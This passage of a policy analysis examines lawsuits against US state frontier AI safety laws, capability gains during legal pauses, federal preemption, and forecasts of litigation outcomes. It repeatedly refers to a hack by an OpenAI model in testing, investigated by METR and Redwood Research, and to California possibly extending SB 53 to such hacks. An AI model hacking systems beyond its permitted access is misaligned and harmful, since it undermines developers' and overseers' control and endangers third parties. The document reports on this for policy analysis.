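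The public learned about the hack from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. Those investigators, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to judge how well OpenAI had responded. A state investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. In February, he told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

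The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI all come from states without a frontier safety law. They relied on consumer protection and data privacy statutes and told OpenAI to preserve its records of the hack.

### How far models would move during a pause

Lawsuits have delayed state AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota, but not yet a frontier safety law. If a lawsuit did delay a frontier safety law, frontier models would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a measure that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table applies that pace to delays from earlier cases and to two hypothetical pauses.

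| Delay | Length | Gain at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's appeal over AB 2013, still pending (the law stayed in force) | 9 months so far | About 11 points |
| Hypothetical one-year pause | 12 months | 14 points |
| Appeal over California's climate disclosure laws | About 15 months | About 18 points |
| Pause of California's net neutrality law | Almost 27 months | About 31 points |
| Hypothetical pause of two and a half years | 30 months | 35 points |
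| Ohio's parental consent law, still on hold | Almost 35 months so far | About 41 points |

A one-year pause is therefore a modest assumption, since the climate appeal lasted slightly longer. A pause of two and a half years falls between the net neutrality and Ohio delays.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released a year later, are roughly 14 points apart on the index. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, are about 35 points apart. In the year before Claude Fable 5 came out, eight other models set a new record on the index. SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model, so a one-year pause could let about eight record-setting models reach the public with no summary required.

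The index measures general ability, not danger, so a 14-point gain might reflect a dangerous new skill in biology or mostly better mathematics. The trend could also change during the pause.

The index also doesn't show what a paused law would have prevented. A pause might have little effect if developers continued to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, or if a court suspended only one clause for one company. The effect also depends on the type of rule. A duty to follow a safety framework would apply to whatever models existed when enforcement resumed, but a fixed list of required tests could be out of date by then.

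Legislators can cause the same kind of delay without a lawsuit. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the legislature had postponed the audits it requires until January 2028. At the pace Epoch AI reports, the best models will gain about 20 points between those dates.

### Other states and Congress

Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because of the threat to broadband funding, but no state is known to have dropped a frontier safety bill because of a lawsuit. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states that went ahead despite the pressure. Connecticut's governor signed a law with whistleblower protections for frontier AI workers on May 27, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a month after the Justice Department joined xAI's case in Colorado. It may be a coincidence, but a cautious legislature would choose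 whistleblower protections because they are the kind of clause least open to a free-speech challenge.

The risk of caution will grow if developers sue more often. Ben Rashkovich of LASST told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably."

No federal rule has replaced a frontier safety law either. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass one in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. On election night Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, at least four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for a light-touch law instead, because any bill must get past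 President Trump's veto.

Hashim's version would go further on safety than any state law. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and barred states from adding to it, the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed would become national, and California could no longer close it.

### How challenges could improve safety

A lawsuit can get rid of a bad law. Colorado's governor and attorney general both had serious doubts about SB 24-205, and the state replaced it with clearer duties. Ziosi acknowledges that acting too early on AI "risks entrenching ineffective policies." A badly drafted safety law can also do harm beyond its cost by letting legislators believe they have dealt with a problem. If a court struck down SB 53's unclear deception clause, California might write one that covers future incidents like the Hugging Face hack.

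A strong federal standard could also work better than several state ones. At least sixteen state attorneys general have pursued OpenAI over the hack, and most of them lack experts on frontier models. One federal agency with technical staff and the power to enter a developer's offices would probably learn more.

The third argument is that compliance leaves employees less time to watch the models. The attorneys general quoted a Reuters report that OpenAI runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Those employees might also have to write quarterly summaries for California, file reports within 72 hours in New York and prepare for audits in Illinois. If a developer had 100 people testing for dangerous behavior and compliance took up the equivalent of five, it would lose 5 percent of its testing capacity.

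There is no public data on how much staff time compliance takes. SB 53 limits the burden by letting developers put the required information in the model cards they already publish, and lawyers can do some of the work. Overstretched staff are also a reason to require better monitoring, because competition gives each developer an incentive to keep testing quickly.

The argument about bad laws is convincing for Colorado but less so for the frontier safety laws. Opponents of those laws mostly asked for fewer duties, and the narrower definition of an incident made SB 53 less useful. The federal argument is the best of the three, but it depends on Congress passing a strong standard before the state laws lose their force.

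### Who might sue, and what legislators will do

xAI is the developer most likely to sue over a frontier safety law. It has brought all the developer lawsuits so far, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and would find it awkward to attack a similar law. A trade association is a more likely challenger to the Illinois audits, because TechNet has already objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments. The Justice Department could also sue, but its usual arguments are weak against these laws.

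A lawsuit would most likely target the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling helps a challenger in California, but SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and judges have held much shorter delays against xAI. A challenger to the New York or Illinois law could file promptly but would have less helpful precedent. Partly for these reasons, a lawsuit is far from certain.

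The percentages below are rough estimates.

| Prediction | Deciding event or date | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues to block the RAISE Act before it takes effect | January 1, 2027 | 90% | A complaint filed by December 31, 2026 |
| California's first summary of SB 53 incidents counts five or fewer | Summary due January 1, 2027 | 75% | A count of six or more |
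| No federal law displaces SB 53's reporting duties in the first half of 2027 | June 30, 2027 | 80% | A signed law that does so |
| The Ninth Circuit rules in *xAI v. Bonta* and leaves all of AB 2013 in force | December 31, 2027 | 70% | An order blocking any part of it, or no ruling by then |
| A developer, trade association or the Justice Department sues over a frontier safety law | December 31, 2027 | 55% | No complaint by then |
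| If a developer brings the first such case, it is xAI, and compelled speech is its main claim | The first complaint by a developer | 70% | Another developer, or another main claim |
| California extends SB 53 to hacks by models in testing, even if nobody is hurt | December 31, 2027 | 60% | No signed amendment by then |
| The next state to pass a frontier safety law requires independent audits | That law's signing | 55% | A law without them |
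| Illinois's audit duty begins on schedule | January 1, 2028 | 65% | A court order, non-enforcement agreement, amendment or federal law that stops or postpones it |

A last-minute xAI lawsuit against the RAISE Act seems unlikely, because the amended act closely resembles a California law that xAI has not challenged. But xAI has twice sued only days before a law took effect, so the prediction about the act could still prove wrong within weeks.

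California is more likely than not to amend its law, because OpenAI has asked for an amendment and state officials have publicly explained why the current law did not apply. The main obstacle is that Congress could preempt state rules before the legislature acts.

If the Ninth Circuit applies the lenient *Zauderer* test in *xAI v. Bonta*, states can copy SB 53's reporting duties with more confidence. If it applies a stricter test, legislators will probably separate facts from conclusions in disclosure rules, or turn to rules on conduct, which developers have usually opposed more strongly than disclosure.
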